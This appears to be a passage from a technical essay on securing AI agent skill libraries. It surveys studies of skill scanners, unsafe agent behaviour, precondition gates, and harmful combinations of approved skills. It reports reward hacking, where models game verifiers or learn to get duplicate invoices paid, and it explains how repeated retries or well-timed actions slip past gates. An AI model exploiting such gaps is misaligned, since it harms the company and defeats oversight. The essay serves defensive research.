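The rows are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different skills and defined "bad" differently. Cisco's scanner appears twice with very different results, which must be partly due to different thresholds for counting an alert.

Because most skills are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 submissions are malicious. At the rates Truong-Le and colleagues measured, Cisco's scanner would catch 91 of them and also flag about 5,400 harmless skills, so about one flag in 60 would be correct. Their own system would catch 85 and flag 825 harmless skills, so about one flag in 11 would be correct. A person would still have to examine every flagged skill, and the malicious skills that the scanner missed would get through.

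Holzbauer and colleagues found indirect evidence that most flags raised in practice are false. Three marketplaces flagged between 6 and 46.8 per cent of skills. The researchers compared 2,887 flagged skills, each paired with the software project it came from, to see whether the skill's behaviour made sense as part of that project. Only 15 pairs still looked suspicious. However, a harmful skill can sit inside a consistent-looking project, and the researchers treat the check as a way to sort alerts, not as a final judgement on whether a skill is safe.

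A reviewing tool's published accuracy can also depend on whose skills the developers tested, so the requirement that tests resemble use applies to the tool as well. SkillFortify is a formal analyser, meaning that it reasons about every behaviour its model of the skill allows. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, reports that it caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones on a synthetic benchmark built for the purpose. Bhardwaj notes that the formal guarantee limits what the analyser can miss but not false alarms. In Wang and colleagues' test, it flagged half of the harmless skills, even though part of that test came from SkillFortify's own benchmark. However, they gave it only each skill's main instruction text, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

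*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a scanner tested with a range of language models. With the strongest model, the scanner exceeded 0.98 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. The rate of false alarms varied considerably between models. This too was the developers' own benchmark, but the results suggest that scanners will improve as models do.

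### Skills that do more than the task needs

A skill that isn't malicious can still do more than its task requires. One publicly available skill tracks and charts a user's working sessions, but it also instructs the agent to send the report, along with network settings and the user's command history, to an outside recipient. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for finding such excess actions. It defines an action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or if the task would succeed without it.

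SkillScope turns the skill's instructions and code into a graph of actions, linked by step order and data flow. A language model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and keeps the doubtful ones for testing. For each doubtful action, SkillScope writes user requests that should lead the agent to it, then runs the skill twice on each request, once as published and once with the action disabled. A language model then judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still completed the task.

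On 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope caught 95 of the 100 that were over-privileged and raised 6 false alarms. The best of six other scanners caught 86 with 12 false alarms, and the worst caught 14 with 32. Most of those scanners look for malicious skills rather than over-privileged ones, so the comparison favours SkillScope. It is more informative to compare SkillScope with a variant that assessed the actions without running the skill. That variant caught 82 with 25 false alarms, so the paired runs account for much of the accuracy.

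Wu and colleagues then applied the system to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, and it flagged 6,590 as over-privileged, just under 10 per cent. In a manual check of 300 flagged skills, about 94 per cent of the flags were correct after weighting. They did not check how many over-privileged skills the system had missed.

The definition depends on the request, which creates a problem for one-off approval. Sending a report to a colleague is right when the user asks for it and wrong when the user wants only a local summary, so reviewers can't tell which it will be by reading the skill in advance. A closed library can avoid some of this problem by splitting the skill. If `make_report` cannot send anything and `send_report` is a separate call, each has a fixed set of effects that reviewers can approve, and the gate can check the request before anything is sent. Splitting creates more skills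 and more ways to combine them, including pairs that do harm only when used together.

### Whether agents notice a bad skill

If review misses something, the agent might still recognise the danger when it uses the skill. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenSkillRisk* with 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. They paired each skill with a harmless user request in an isolated environment, where dummy services recorded what the agent tried to do. The library was open, since all the agents worked from a command line. The agents were prompted to put the user's goal above the skill's instructions and to remember that users might not know of hidden risks.

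The 15 combinations of model and agent software took the unsafe action in 17 to 53 per cent of cases. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones generally did better within the same software, so current figures may be lower. On average, the agents acted unsafely with 22 per cent of the plainly malicious skills and 36 per cent of those whose danger depended on context, such as a step that would be fine if the user had authorised it. Reviewers who read skills in advance also have the least information for judging the context-dependent ones.

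Recognising a risk did not always stop the agent. In 2 to 8 per cent of cases, depending on the combination, it reported the danger but took the action anyway, or reported it only after acting. One agent warned the user in 73 per cent of cases and still acted unsafely in 27 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also wrote a guard skill, a set of safety instructions based on the kinds of attack in their own benchmark. The model can ignore these instructions even when they are loaded. When four of the agents could choose whether to load the guard, the rate of unsafe actions fell by 1 to 4 percentage points. When the software always loaded it first, the rate fell by 11 to 21 points. However, the agents then wrongly refused or restricted 22.5 per cent of a separate set of 40 harmless skills, compared with under 2 per cent when loading was optional.

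### Approval covers one version in one environment

A review covers the files the reviewer had, running on the systems the reviewer knew, and both change. Xiong and Zhang found that 41 per cent of ClawHub's listings had more than one version. A skill's behaviour can also change while its own files stay the same, because its code may fetch software packages that other people update, and its instructions may refer the agent to a web page whose owner can rewrite it after approval.

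Control of the project that hosts a skill can also pass to someone else. Two of the marketplaces that Holzbauer and colleagues studied don't store the skills they list, but send users to the author's own project. The researchers found seven abandoned projects that a stranger could have taken over, which together hosted 121 listed skills. One of those skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

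Even a skill with no outside references can stop being correct. Suppose the company begins buying from an American supplier, and its order book stores amounts without a currency. The code version of `match_to_order` now compares euros with dollars. Its proof still holds because it concerned only the numbers, but the approval also assumed that all amounts were in the same currency, and nobody wrote that into P. The instruction version also depends on the language model, so when the company switches to a newer model, the 3,000 clean trials apply only to the old system. A change in the mix of suppliers may be enough to make the network version incorrect.

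### Remedies and what they leave open

The simplest remedy is to pin the version. The library stores a fingerprint of the approved files (a short code computed from their contents), and the executor refuses to run files with a different fingerprint. Jiang and colleagues recommend pinning so that a compromised update can't spread automatically to every user. To be useful, the pin also has to cover the packages the code uses, the version of the model that reads the instructions, and a stored copy of any page the instructions refer to, because these all affect behaviour. It can't cover the bank's systems or the contents of the order book. Pinning also leaves mistakes in place longer, because a security fix is a new version and has to wait for its own review.

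A signed release lets the library confirm who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the skill is safe, as Xiong and Zhang stress, because a malicious author can sign a malicious skill. A reviewer's signature would be more informative, especially if it also covered the contract, the test results and the test environment, but its value would still depend on the quality of the review.

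With least privilege, each skill gets only the access it needs. If `match_to_order` has a database account that can only read orders and invoices, it can't change any records, even if reviewers misread its code. This works equally well for all three forms, so it is especially valuable for the two that reviewers can't read. The operating system or the database has to enforce the limit. Wu and colleagues tried a softer method, in which SkillScope rewrites a skill so that the excessive action runs only if the request calls for it. All 249 legitimate tasks in their test still succeeded, compared with 144 when they removed the actions. But 13 of the 95 skills remained over-privileged, partly because the new condition is itself an instruction that the model can overlook. Neither method helps with access that a skill needs. `schedule_payment` has to be able to send money, so a mistake in it can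 send money to the wrong place.

The last remedy is to review again. For the code version, a reviewer can compare the old and new files and concentrate on the lines that differ. For instructions and networks, a small change to the text or the training can alter behaviour anywhere, so all the statistical evidence has to be collected again. A company that replaces its model every two months needs another 3,000 labelled invoices each time. Jiang and colleagues also recommend watching approved skills in operation and withdrawing trust from one that makes unexpected calls. That would catch a matching skill that contacted an outside server. It would probably not catch the currency mistake, because the skill makes the same calls as before and no file in the library has changed.

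## Preconditions and the measurements they depend on

A contract covers only runs that start with the precondition true, so a skill that passed review can still do harm if the gate lets it start when the precondition is false. The gate tests an estimate of the world, based on database fields, sensor readings or a model's scores.

Software can evaluate some lines of the `schedule_payment` contract exactly, such as whether the amount is at most €10,000 and whether the account number matches the one on file. If such a check goes wrong, the fault is in the record, not the comparison. Other lines look just as exact but depend on an earlier judgement. For example, the gate can look up which order `match_to_order` linked to the invoice, but that may be the wrong order. An exact check can't correct a wrong guess in the data, so reviewers need to trace each field back to whatever wrote it.

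Robots have few exact preconditions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a camera image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and contact with other things uncertain. A closed gripper doesn't confirm a secure grasp, and a robot that has completed the motions of washing a cup needs a separate, observable test of whether the cup is clean. To check a precondition such as "the cup is empty", a trained model usually takes an image and returns a score between 0 and 1. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, warns that such a score is not automatically a calibrated probability. If the scores are calibrated, about 95 per cent of the cups scored 0.95 are empty, which someone has to check by labelling a sample and counting.

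### Learned preconditions

SayCan, a robot system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, replaces the yes-or-no precondition with a learned estimate. The robot can act only through a closed library of short skills, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table", which are themselves neural networks. Given an instruction, the system chooses one skill at each step.

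1. A language model scores every skill's description by how likely it is to be a useful next step.
2. A second network, the value function, estimates from the camera image how likely each skill is to succeed if it starts now.
3. The system multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product.
4. It adds that skill to the list of steps so far and repeats, until "done" scores highest.

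Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness and 0.1 for success, a product of 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, a product of 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84 per cent of the time and carried out the task 74 per cent of the time. Without the value function, it chose correctly 67 per cent of the time. The difference was largest on 11 instructions that tested awareness of the robot's current situation, where SayCan chose correctly 64 per cent of the time with the value function and 18 per cent without it. Ahn and colleagues attributed 35 per cent of the full system's errors to the value function and the rest to the language model.

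SayCan runs the skill with the highest product of success estimate and language-model score. It sets no minimum, so a skill with a 5 per cent chance of success will run if every other product is lower. The success estimate also doesn't measure safety. The value function learned from a reward of 1 when a skill succeeded and 0 otherwise, with human raters judging success from video, so a robot that knocked over a glass while fetching a can could still earn the 1. A similar estimate for `schedule_payment` would score a transfer to a fraudster's account close to 1, since the bank will complete it without difficulty. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) extends the product to whole sequences, in which one failed skill fails the plan, but it also estimates only success.

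A safety condition has to be able to block a call whatever the other scores are. Training a third network to estimate safety and multiplying by its score would not be enough, because a high usefulness score could make up for a low safety score. For example, an action scoring 0.9 for usefulness and 0.5 for safety (a product of 0.45) would beat one scoring 0.4 and 1.0 (a product of 0.40).

Interest functions go further than SayCan because the start condition is learned from reward. In *Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020), each option has a function I(s) in place of a fixed initiation set. The chance of choosing an option in state s is proportional to I(s) times the controller's preference for that option. A fixed set is the special case in which I is 1 inside the set and 0 outside. Training raises I(s) in states where starting the option leads to more reward. The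 agents acted only through a closed library of options, but they also learned what each option did, so nothing in the library was vetted.

In a small grid of four rooms, agents with interest functions needed roughly 100 fewer steps to reach the goal than agents without them, and each option came to specialise in part of the grid. The drawback for oversight is that learning the start condition removes the separation between gate and controller, since the condition loosens wherever loosening it increases reward. A designer who wants both the learning benefit and the separation could fix the interest function I at 0 outside a reviewed set of states and let the agent learn its values only inside that set.

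A system can also learn preconditions that people can read. *SkillWrapper* (2025) groups a skill's successful runs by their effects and keeps as preconditions whatever was true at the start of every run in a group. Its proof that the learned preconditions agree with the true ones covers only the transitions in the data. If the robot only practised with the lights on, "the lights are on" may become a precondition, and the preconditions won't cover a hazard that never came up during practice.

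### What a 2 per cent error rate means

Suppose the controller proposes 10,000 payments, 500 of which fail the true precondition, and the gate wrongly accepts 2 per cent of those 500. Ten bad payments go through. The 2 per cent is a false-accept rate, which *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines as the share of truly incorrect cases that a checker accepts, so the denominator is the 500 bad payments rather than all 10,000.

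The gate's false-accept rate is an average over different kinds of mistake. If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of bad proposals and the gate accepts a fraction fᵢ of that kind, the overall rate is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … Suppose 490 of the 500 bad proposals have a wrong amount or account, which the gate always catches. The other 10 are repeat bills, under new invoice numbers, for deliveries the company has already paid for, and the gate never catches those. The rate is then 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1, or 2 per cent.

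The f's are properties of the gate, but the w's depend on what the controller proposes. Suppose training gives the controller a point for every payment that goes through. It may learn that when it uses `ask_supplier` to request a fresh copy of a paid invoice, the copy sometimes arrives with a new number, and paying it earns a second point. If 250 of the next 500 bad proposals are of this kind and only those get through, the false-accept rate is 50 per cent, even though the gate has not changed.

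The false-accept rate can also rise without any extra harm. If training penalises blocked calls, the controller may stop proposing the 490 bad payments that the gate catches. The same ten bad payments still go through, but the rate is now 100 per cent. The number of bad payments that go through is therefore a better measure to track than the false-accept rate.

If errors are instead random on every call, the mix of proposals doesn't matter, but a controller can get a bad proposal through by repeating it. If a language model judges the match and has an independent 2 per cent chance of error each time, a controller that submits the same bad payment 35 times has about an even chance of getting it through (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51). The gate should therefore store its refusals and not judge an unchanged proposal twice.

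The evidence that this happens comes mostly from training language models against automatic checkers of their answers, with no skill library involved. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the true score could be computed exactly. A model had to name the features that decided whether a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. One checker tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so it could not detect unnecessary ones. After 150 training steps, that checker's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to name eight features when only three mattered. In repeat runs with other models and settings, the damage was always in the same direction, but its size varied and the researchers could not explain why.

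*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a checker that did well on a fixed test set failed when used in training. The model learned to pass with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, finds that training often works despite random errors, but that a systematic false accept matters if the model can produce the output that triggers it. For the invoice agent, it is therefore more urgent to find out whether any sequence of calls leads to a second invoice number than to measure the average error rate.

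In these experiments the checker's score was the reward. A gate puts similar pressure on the controller only if the reward depends on getting through it, as when the agent earns a point per completed payment. If an auditor's later verdict set the reward instead, the controller would lose points for exploiting the gate, provided the auditor noticed. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, says researchers have barely studied how far a robot's policy can be trained against a learned checker before the score stops tracking performance on the task. It recommends rescoring the robot's runs with a panel of checkers not used in training. A company could do the same with a sample of accepted payments after every round of training.

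### Changes between the check and the action

A correct measurement can go out of date. For example, the gate may confirm that no payment for an invoice is waiting, and a second later an employee schedules one by hand. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) found that 56 of 66 ordinary office tasks from an agent benchmark relied on something the agent had read earlier still being true when it acted. The agents could use only the benchmark's tools, which were a closed set but had no contracts. When the researchers combined a check and the action that depended on it into one tool, the average gap between the two fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to run between them.

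Data can change even in a short gap between checking a precondition and writing. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared ways to close this gap. They used a closed library of sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role. In the main test, they changed the data at the worst moment, just before the write. Some changes made the operation unsafe, while others, such as a new audit entry, were harmless.

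| Method | Blocks the write if | Unsafe writes, all trials | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Never | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check first, then write | The precondition was false at the check | 45.5% | 0% |
| System-wide counter | Anything recorded has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Version number | This record has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Precondition inside the write | The precondition is false at that instant | 0% | 0% |

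The separate check gave no protection when a change was timed to land in the gap. When changes arrived at random, it let through at most 0.2 per cent unsafe writes. The gap is therefore dangerous mainly when someone or something can choose the timing, which could include a controller that has learned which moments are advantageous.

The zeros in the table cover only conditions in the written contracts. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that the contracts left out, such as granting a role after its approval had expired, and the precondition check let all five through every time. They also found that the gate must track version numbers itself. When it relied on the version number in the language model's request, 4.9 per cent of decisions ended in an unsafe write, because some models gave a wrong number that happened to match the changed record.

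The information an agent receives when it is blocked affects what it does next. In cases where no retry was safe, small models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters, retried 48.2 per cent of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried 1.6 per cent of the time when they were shown the current data and told which condition had failed. Larger models may respond differently. An explicit reason reduces attempts on the gate, but it also gives a controller in training more information about the gate's limits.

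`schedule_payment` can't check its whole precondition within a single write, because the ledger and the bank's queue are separate systems. It can come close by reserving the invoice. A single database statement checks that the invoice is unpaid and marks it "payment in progress" before the skill contacts the bank. This works if no other program or employee pays an invoice that has this mark.

### Monitoring, stopping and aborting

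Some conditions have to hold the whole time a skill is running. A robot carrying a full cup needs a clear path to the table, but Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan takes in new information about the surroundings only when it chooses the next skill. A monitor that checks such conditions while the skill runs depends on the same sensors as the gate and makes the same kinds of error.

A skill's stopping rule also depends on a measurement. If a grasping skill ends when the gripper has closed, the next skill may start with nothing in the gripper. Quartey's robots use skills that predict their own effects as they move, which helps the robots notice trouble and replan, but these predictions don't confirm that a skill succeeded. The stopping rule should test for the intended result using evidence the skill didn't produce itself. For a skill that schedules a bank transfer, that could be the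 bank's own list of queued transfers.

Once a monitor detects a problem, the skill has to stop in a safe state. `schedule_payment` can stop at any point before it contacts the bank, but after the bank has accepted the transfer, it must either finish the ledger entry or cancel the transfer. A robot holding a hot pan can't simply switch off its motors. Reviewers should check that every abort leaves the system in a state where at least one other skill may start. `refer_to_person` is useful for this because it has almost no preconditions.

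*SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents with open libraries. A language model turns a skill's instructions into an ordered list of steps and adds advice and warnings from earlier successful and failed runs. SkillSentry compares each action with this list before the agent takes it. If the action belongs to a later step, SkillSentry denies it and tells the agent what is missing. It also denies an action that resembles a past failure, but allows it if the agent tries again. When the agent declares the task finished, a second check looks for missing steps.

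Average success on 15 skills, with two coding agents and two models each, rose from 62.6 to 77.7 per cent, and results varied less between runs. Success averaged about 65 per cent when the advice was removed and the checks were kept, so most of the gain seems to come from the advice.

SkillSentry is designed for reliability and would make a poor safety gate. It allows any action it doesn't recognise, and it allows every action if the monitor crashes. It also counts a step as done once the agent has issued the matching commands, whether or not they worked. These choices are sensible for data analysis, where blocking a correct step does more harm than allowing a wrong one, but a safety gate for payments should block them if it crashes.

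### Choosing plans by their preconditions

Preconditions can also help assess plans before anything runs. In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) had a vision-language model write 12 plans for each of 15 simulated household scenes. The library was closed, with six skills: pick, place, push, pour, open and close. A program discarded plans that were badly formed, named objects that weren't there or required unreachable positions. It then stepped through the rest and computed the share of skills whose preconditions held when their turn came.

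Picking the plan with the highest share gave a successful and safe plan in 13 of 15 scenes (0.87). The first plan the model wrote was successful and safe in 12 scenes (0.80), and a random choice among the plans that survived the first checks was in 11 (0.73). The one-scene advantage over the first plan came from a scene where that plan broke a precondition. In the two scenes that every method failed, none of the 12 plans was safe. With three other models, picking by preconditions again scored 0.87, while the first plans scored 0.87, 0.87 and 0.80. Picking by preconditions therefore never did worse than the first plan, but it gained at most one scene.

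The program also read each precondition from a perfect symbolic description of the scene, and no robot carried out the plans. The experiment is weak evidence that checking preconditions improves plans, and it provides no evidence about what happens when the system has to determine from camera images whether the drawer is open. Even a plan that meets every precondition can be dangerous.

### Strict and loose gates

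A stricter gate stops more bad calls and more good ones. In the payment example, suppose the gate also blocks 1 per cent of the 9,500 valid payments, so that employees handle 95 needless referrals. A stricter setting might cut the bad payments from ten to five but block 5 per cent of the valid ones, or 475. Stopping five more bad payments then requires 380 extra referrals, or 76 for each. At €10 of an employee's time per referral, the stricter setting is worthwhile if a bad payment loses the company more than €760 on average.

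Each skill needs its own acceptance threshold because the costs of errors differ between skills. If a wrongly accepted call costs L and a wrongly blocked one costs c, the gate should accept when its estimated probability that the precondition holds exceeds L/(L + c). For a €4,000 loss and a €10 referral, the threshold is 0.9975. For an unnecessary question to a supplier, which might cost €5, the threshold is about 0.33 if the referral still costs €10, so the gate can let such questions through even when the precondition is in doubt.

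The rule works only with calibrated probabilities, and high thresholds are hard to verify. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 1,200 accepted cases without an error to show that scores above 0.9975 correspond to an error rate below 0.25%. The same choice of threshold arises in robotics. *Experience-Guided Initiation Search for Learned Skills in Skill Composition* (2026) counts a starting position as reliable if the skill succeeds from there with at least a chosen probability. Raising that probability leaves fewer reliable starting positions, and the robot may not be able to reach any of them.

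A strict gate can prevent agents from completing most of their work. In the busiest test that Zheng and colleagues ran, with 70 per cent of the changes harmless, agents safely completed 77.8 per cent of attempts when the gate checked the precondition itself, 33.5 per cent when it checked the version number, and 3.5 per cent when it checked the system-wide counter. None of the three gates allowed an unsafe write, so the two stricter ones were no safer in that test. They did better on the five hazards missing from the contracts, blocking three each. A stricter gate can therefore be a reasonable choice when the skill runs rarely and reviewers doubt that they have listed every condition.

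Better measurement can reduce both kinds of error at once. *ReinforceGen* (2025) found that a robot skill's success rate dropped sharply with small errors in the estimated starting position of the arm. The system repeats the estimate at every step of the approach, as the wrist camera gets a closer view, rather than applying a stricter threshold, which would have kept the robot from starting. Similarly, when a match is doubtful, the invoice agent can use `ask_supplier` to confirm the order number before it proposes the payment.

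## When approved skills combine into harmful behaviour

Even if the gate measures every precondition correctly, it can permit a harmful sequence of calls. The strongest claim for a closed library is that every sequence the gate permits is acceptable, so even a controller that is confused, badly trained or working against the company can't choose an unacceptable one. The argument about double payments covered only one property, whereas the full claim covers everything the company wants to prevent. Reviewers can't establish the full claim by approving skills one at a time.

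### The worst case over all controllers

To state the claim exactly, count as a controller any rule, however strange, that looks at the trace so far and picks the next call. Let V(s) be the highest probability of eventual harm that any such rule could bring about from situation s. If harm has already happened in s, V(s) is 1. Otherwise

V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, c) V(s′)

The sum covers the situations s′ where call c might end, each weighted by its probability P. The maximum is over the calls c that the gate permits in s. If loops leave several solutions, the smallest one is correct. A planner does the same calculation to find the best behaviour, with reward in place of harm. The claim for the library is that V is zero, or acceptably small, in the agent's starting situation.

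The worst case can be much riskier than the typical one. Suppose an employee must confirm every change of bank details and wrongly confirms one forged request in 100. An ordinary controller passes on a forged request once, so the risk is 1 per cent. The worst controller resubmits it after each refusal. If the employee's mistakes are independent and the number of attempts is unlimited, V is 100 per cent. Limiting the controller to two attempts lowers V to about 2 per cent.

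A small V is valuable because it still holds when the company retrains or replaces the controller. It is also hard to achieve, since V has to cover sequences that no actual controller would pick.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed guarantees of this sort for AI systems in general. The proposal has three parts: a *world model* that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The world model should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, overstate what might happen.

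A closed library fits this scheme well. The probabilities P are the world model, the list of harmful situations is the specification, and the program that computes V is the verifier. The world model only has to describe what the skills can do and how the world may respond. The verifier allows for any choice of skills the controller might make, so it never has to analyse a neural network.

This removes one of the objections to such proposals that Hatfield-Dodds (2024) raised in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that even a small modern model is far too large for verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds's other main objection still applies. After proving something about a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* takes a similar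 view and expects no strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to a list of objections, including the one about world models, and argues that the approach is worth serious investment but does not present it as a solution to all AI risk.

For the invoice agent, the objection is that the verifier's result depends on whether the person who wrote the model thought of forged email. If the model assumes that every message from a supplier's address comes from that supplier, the verifier can correctly prove that no fraudster gets paid, but if the model allows any message to be a forgery, the verifier finds the fraud at once.

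But a cautious model is much easier to write than an accurate one. "Any email may be forged" is a poor description of the company's inbox, but a guarantee proved under that assumption also holds for the real inbox. To prove that something can never happen, the company needs a model that includes every possible event, but it doesn't need to know how often each one occurs. Building such a model is realistic for software that acts through a bank, a ledger and an inbox, but much less so for a robot in a kitchen.

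### Why single-skill review misses combinations

In the fraud described earlier, a forged request leads the agent to put a new account on file, and `schedule_payment` sends the money there. Both skills satisfy their contracts, but the company pays the wrong person.

The payment skill is safe only when the account on file belongs to the supplier, and the update skill can make that condition false. Neither contract states the condition. Someone reviewing the payment skill alone would probably take it for granted, and someone reviewing the update skill alone may not know that anything depends on it.

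Reviewing skills one at a time works again once R is written down as a property that every skill must preserve. The update skill then fails, because a written request doesn't establish who owns an account. The company could fix the skill by requiring an employee to phone the supplier on a number that was on file before the request arrived. But reviewers have to look at the whole library to discover R in the first place. A practical way to do this is to list which skills write each field in the records and which rely on it. Examining every combination of skills instead quickly becomes more work, because 6 skills form 15 pairs, while 60 skills form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three.

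Spera (2026) proved in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that the union of two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe. Spera describes a system by its *capabilities* and by rules that specify which capabilities together produce another. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything obtainable from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

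The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. If an agent starts with only u₁, the rule never applies, so the closure is just u₁ and the set is safe. The same is true of u₂. If the agent starts with both, the rule produces f. In the invoice library, u₁ could be the ability to put any account on file, u₂ the ability to pay the account on file, and f the ability to pay anyone at all. If every rule has a single prerequisite, combining two safe sets is always safe, because anything reachable from the union is already reachable from one of the sets.

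Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper concludes that designing the components better cannot fix the failure. That is too strong for skills with preconditions. The phone call fixes the failure because the repaired skill no longer provides u₁. But someone has to know about the combination to see that the repair is needed.

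Most of the checks a company would want are computationally easy. The number of steps needed to compute a closure is proportional to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m is the number of rules and k is the maximum number of prerequisites per rule. For 60 capabilities and 500 rules with up to four prerequisites each, that is roughly 2,000 steps.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can this library reach anything forbidden? | Easy: one closure |
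| Would adding this skill make it unsafe? | Easy: one more closure |
| Does this unsafe combination need all of its members? | Easy: one closure for the whole set and one with each member left out |
| Which are all the smallest unsafe combinations? | Hard: there can be exponentially many |
| What is the smallest set of new rules that would make a safe library unsafe? | Hard: no known method is fast on every large case |

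Spera classes the third question as hard too (coNP-complete), but the paper's own definition leads directly to the short procedure in the table. The fourth question really is hard, because its list can be very long. Suppose a forbidden outcome has 20 ingredients and either of two skills can supply each one. These 40 skills then contain 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, smallest unsafe combinations. A company with one fixed library doesn't need the list and can compute the closure instead. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), translates the check into a long-established database language. Updating the answer when one rule changes then takes little computation, and the derivation shows reviewers which capabilities combined to produce the forbidden one.

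The method finds chains only among rules that someone has supplied. It also assumes that a capability, once gained, is never used up or withdrawn. The check is therefore cautious, reporting a danger if the required capabilities could combine in some order and quantity. However, it cannot account for a repair that restricts order or quantity. For example, if the company forbids payments to recently changed accounts, both capabilities are still in the library, so the closure still contains f.

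### How common risky combinations are

Spera found joint dependencies in 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded runs of agents using several tools. Most such dependencies need not be dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, producing a travel itinerary requires both a booked flight and a booked hotel.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a measurement system called SkillReact to look for dangerous combinations of skills in the ClawHub registry. They labelled each of 1,520 skills with the capabilities it appeared to have, from a list of eight that included reading files and sending data over the network, and defined ten combinations of capabilities as forbidden. More than half of the skills had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and in 22.25 per cent of these, the two skills together had a forbidden combination that neither had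 alone.

That figure is far too high as an estimate of real danger. SkillReact detected capabilities by searching for patterns in text and code, so a phrase such as "no API keys needed" could count as access to credentials. Wang and colleagues audited 200 hits, each a match between one pair of skills and one forbidden combination. After weighting by how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2 per cent of hits were real risks (95 per cent interval 11.3 to 27.4). If a pair's hits tend to be real or false together, about 4 per cent of all pairs are risky.

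Even at a rate of 4 per cent, ten skills picked at random from the 651 would contain about 1.8 risky pairs on average among their 45 pairs, although each skill passed its own check. The audit is a weak point because it relied on one person, who saw the verdicts of two language models before deciding. The study also left out larger groups, in which a third skill may supply what a pair lacks to cause harm.

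SkillReact concerns open libraries and assumes that the agent can use all its installed skills in one session with nothing separating them. To test whether a risky pair of skills also changes behaviour, Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request and varied only the skills in the prompt. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with the risky pair. The models had no tools, so compliance refers to what they wrote.

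The risky pair of skills therefore did not raise compliance, which depended on the request and the model. This is unsurprising in an open runtime, where an agent with a command line doesn't need a particular pair of skills to do harm. Vetting combinations there removes some convenient routes to harm, but the agent can still use the command line.

The control has little bearing on closed libraries, because an agent in a closed library can't act at all without skills, however willing it is to comply. Each added skill extends what a badly behaved controller could do. The static part of the study, which covers what a set of skills makes possible, is therefore more relevant. Its 4 per cent figure doesn't carry over, though, because well-designed closed skills are much narrower than SkillReact's labels. The label "Can send data over the network" covers both a general upload tool and a skill that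 sends a supplier one of five standard questions.

Wang and colleagues propose running the check whenever a user installs a skill. Their checker takes less than a millisecond to compare the combined capabilities of all installed skills with the forbidden list. A closed library could run the same check before each release, using more precise labels that reviewers assign by hand.

### Plans that meet every precondition and still do harm

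A controller can also combine permitted skills into harmful behaviour simply by overlooking a danger. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested this with 23 language models that planned for simulated robots. For each task, a model received a fixed set of actions with preconditions and effects, and wrote a complete plan using only those actions.

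In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table and putting it in a drawer both achieve the goal and meet every precondition, but only the drawer keeps the knife from the child. The description given to the models included the child's position near the table but not the danger of leaving the knife there. An automatic checker scored each plan based on which actions were harmful in which states.

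On 1,044 of the harder tasks, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting produced a workable plan 99.5 per cent of the time, and 81.4 per cent of those plans were safe. The other 190 or so plans were dangerous but would have passed a check of only the written preconditions. Gemini 3 Pro failed to find a workable plan for 0.4 per cent of tasks but produced dangerous plans for more than 28 per cent.

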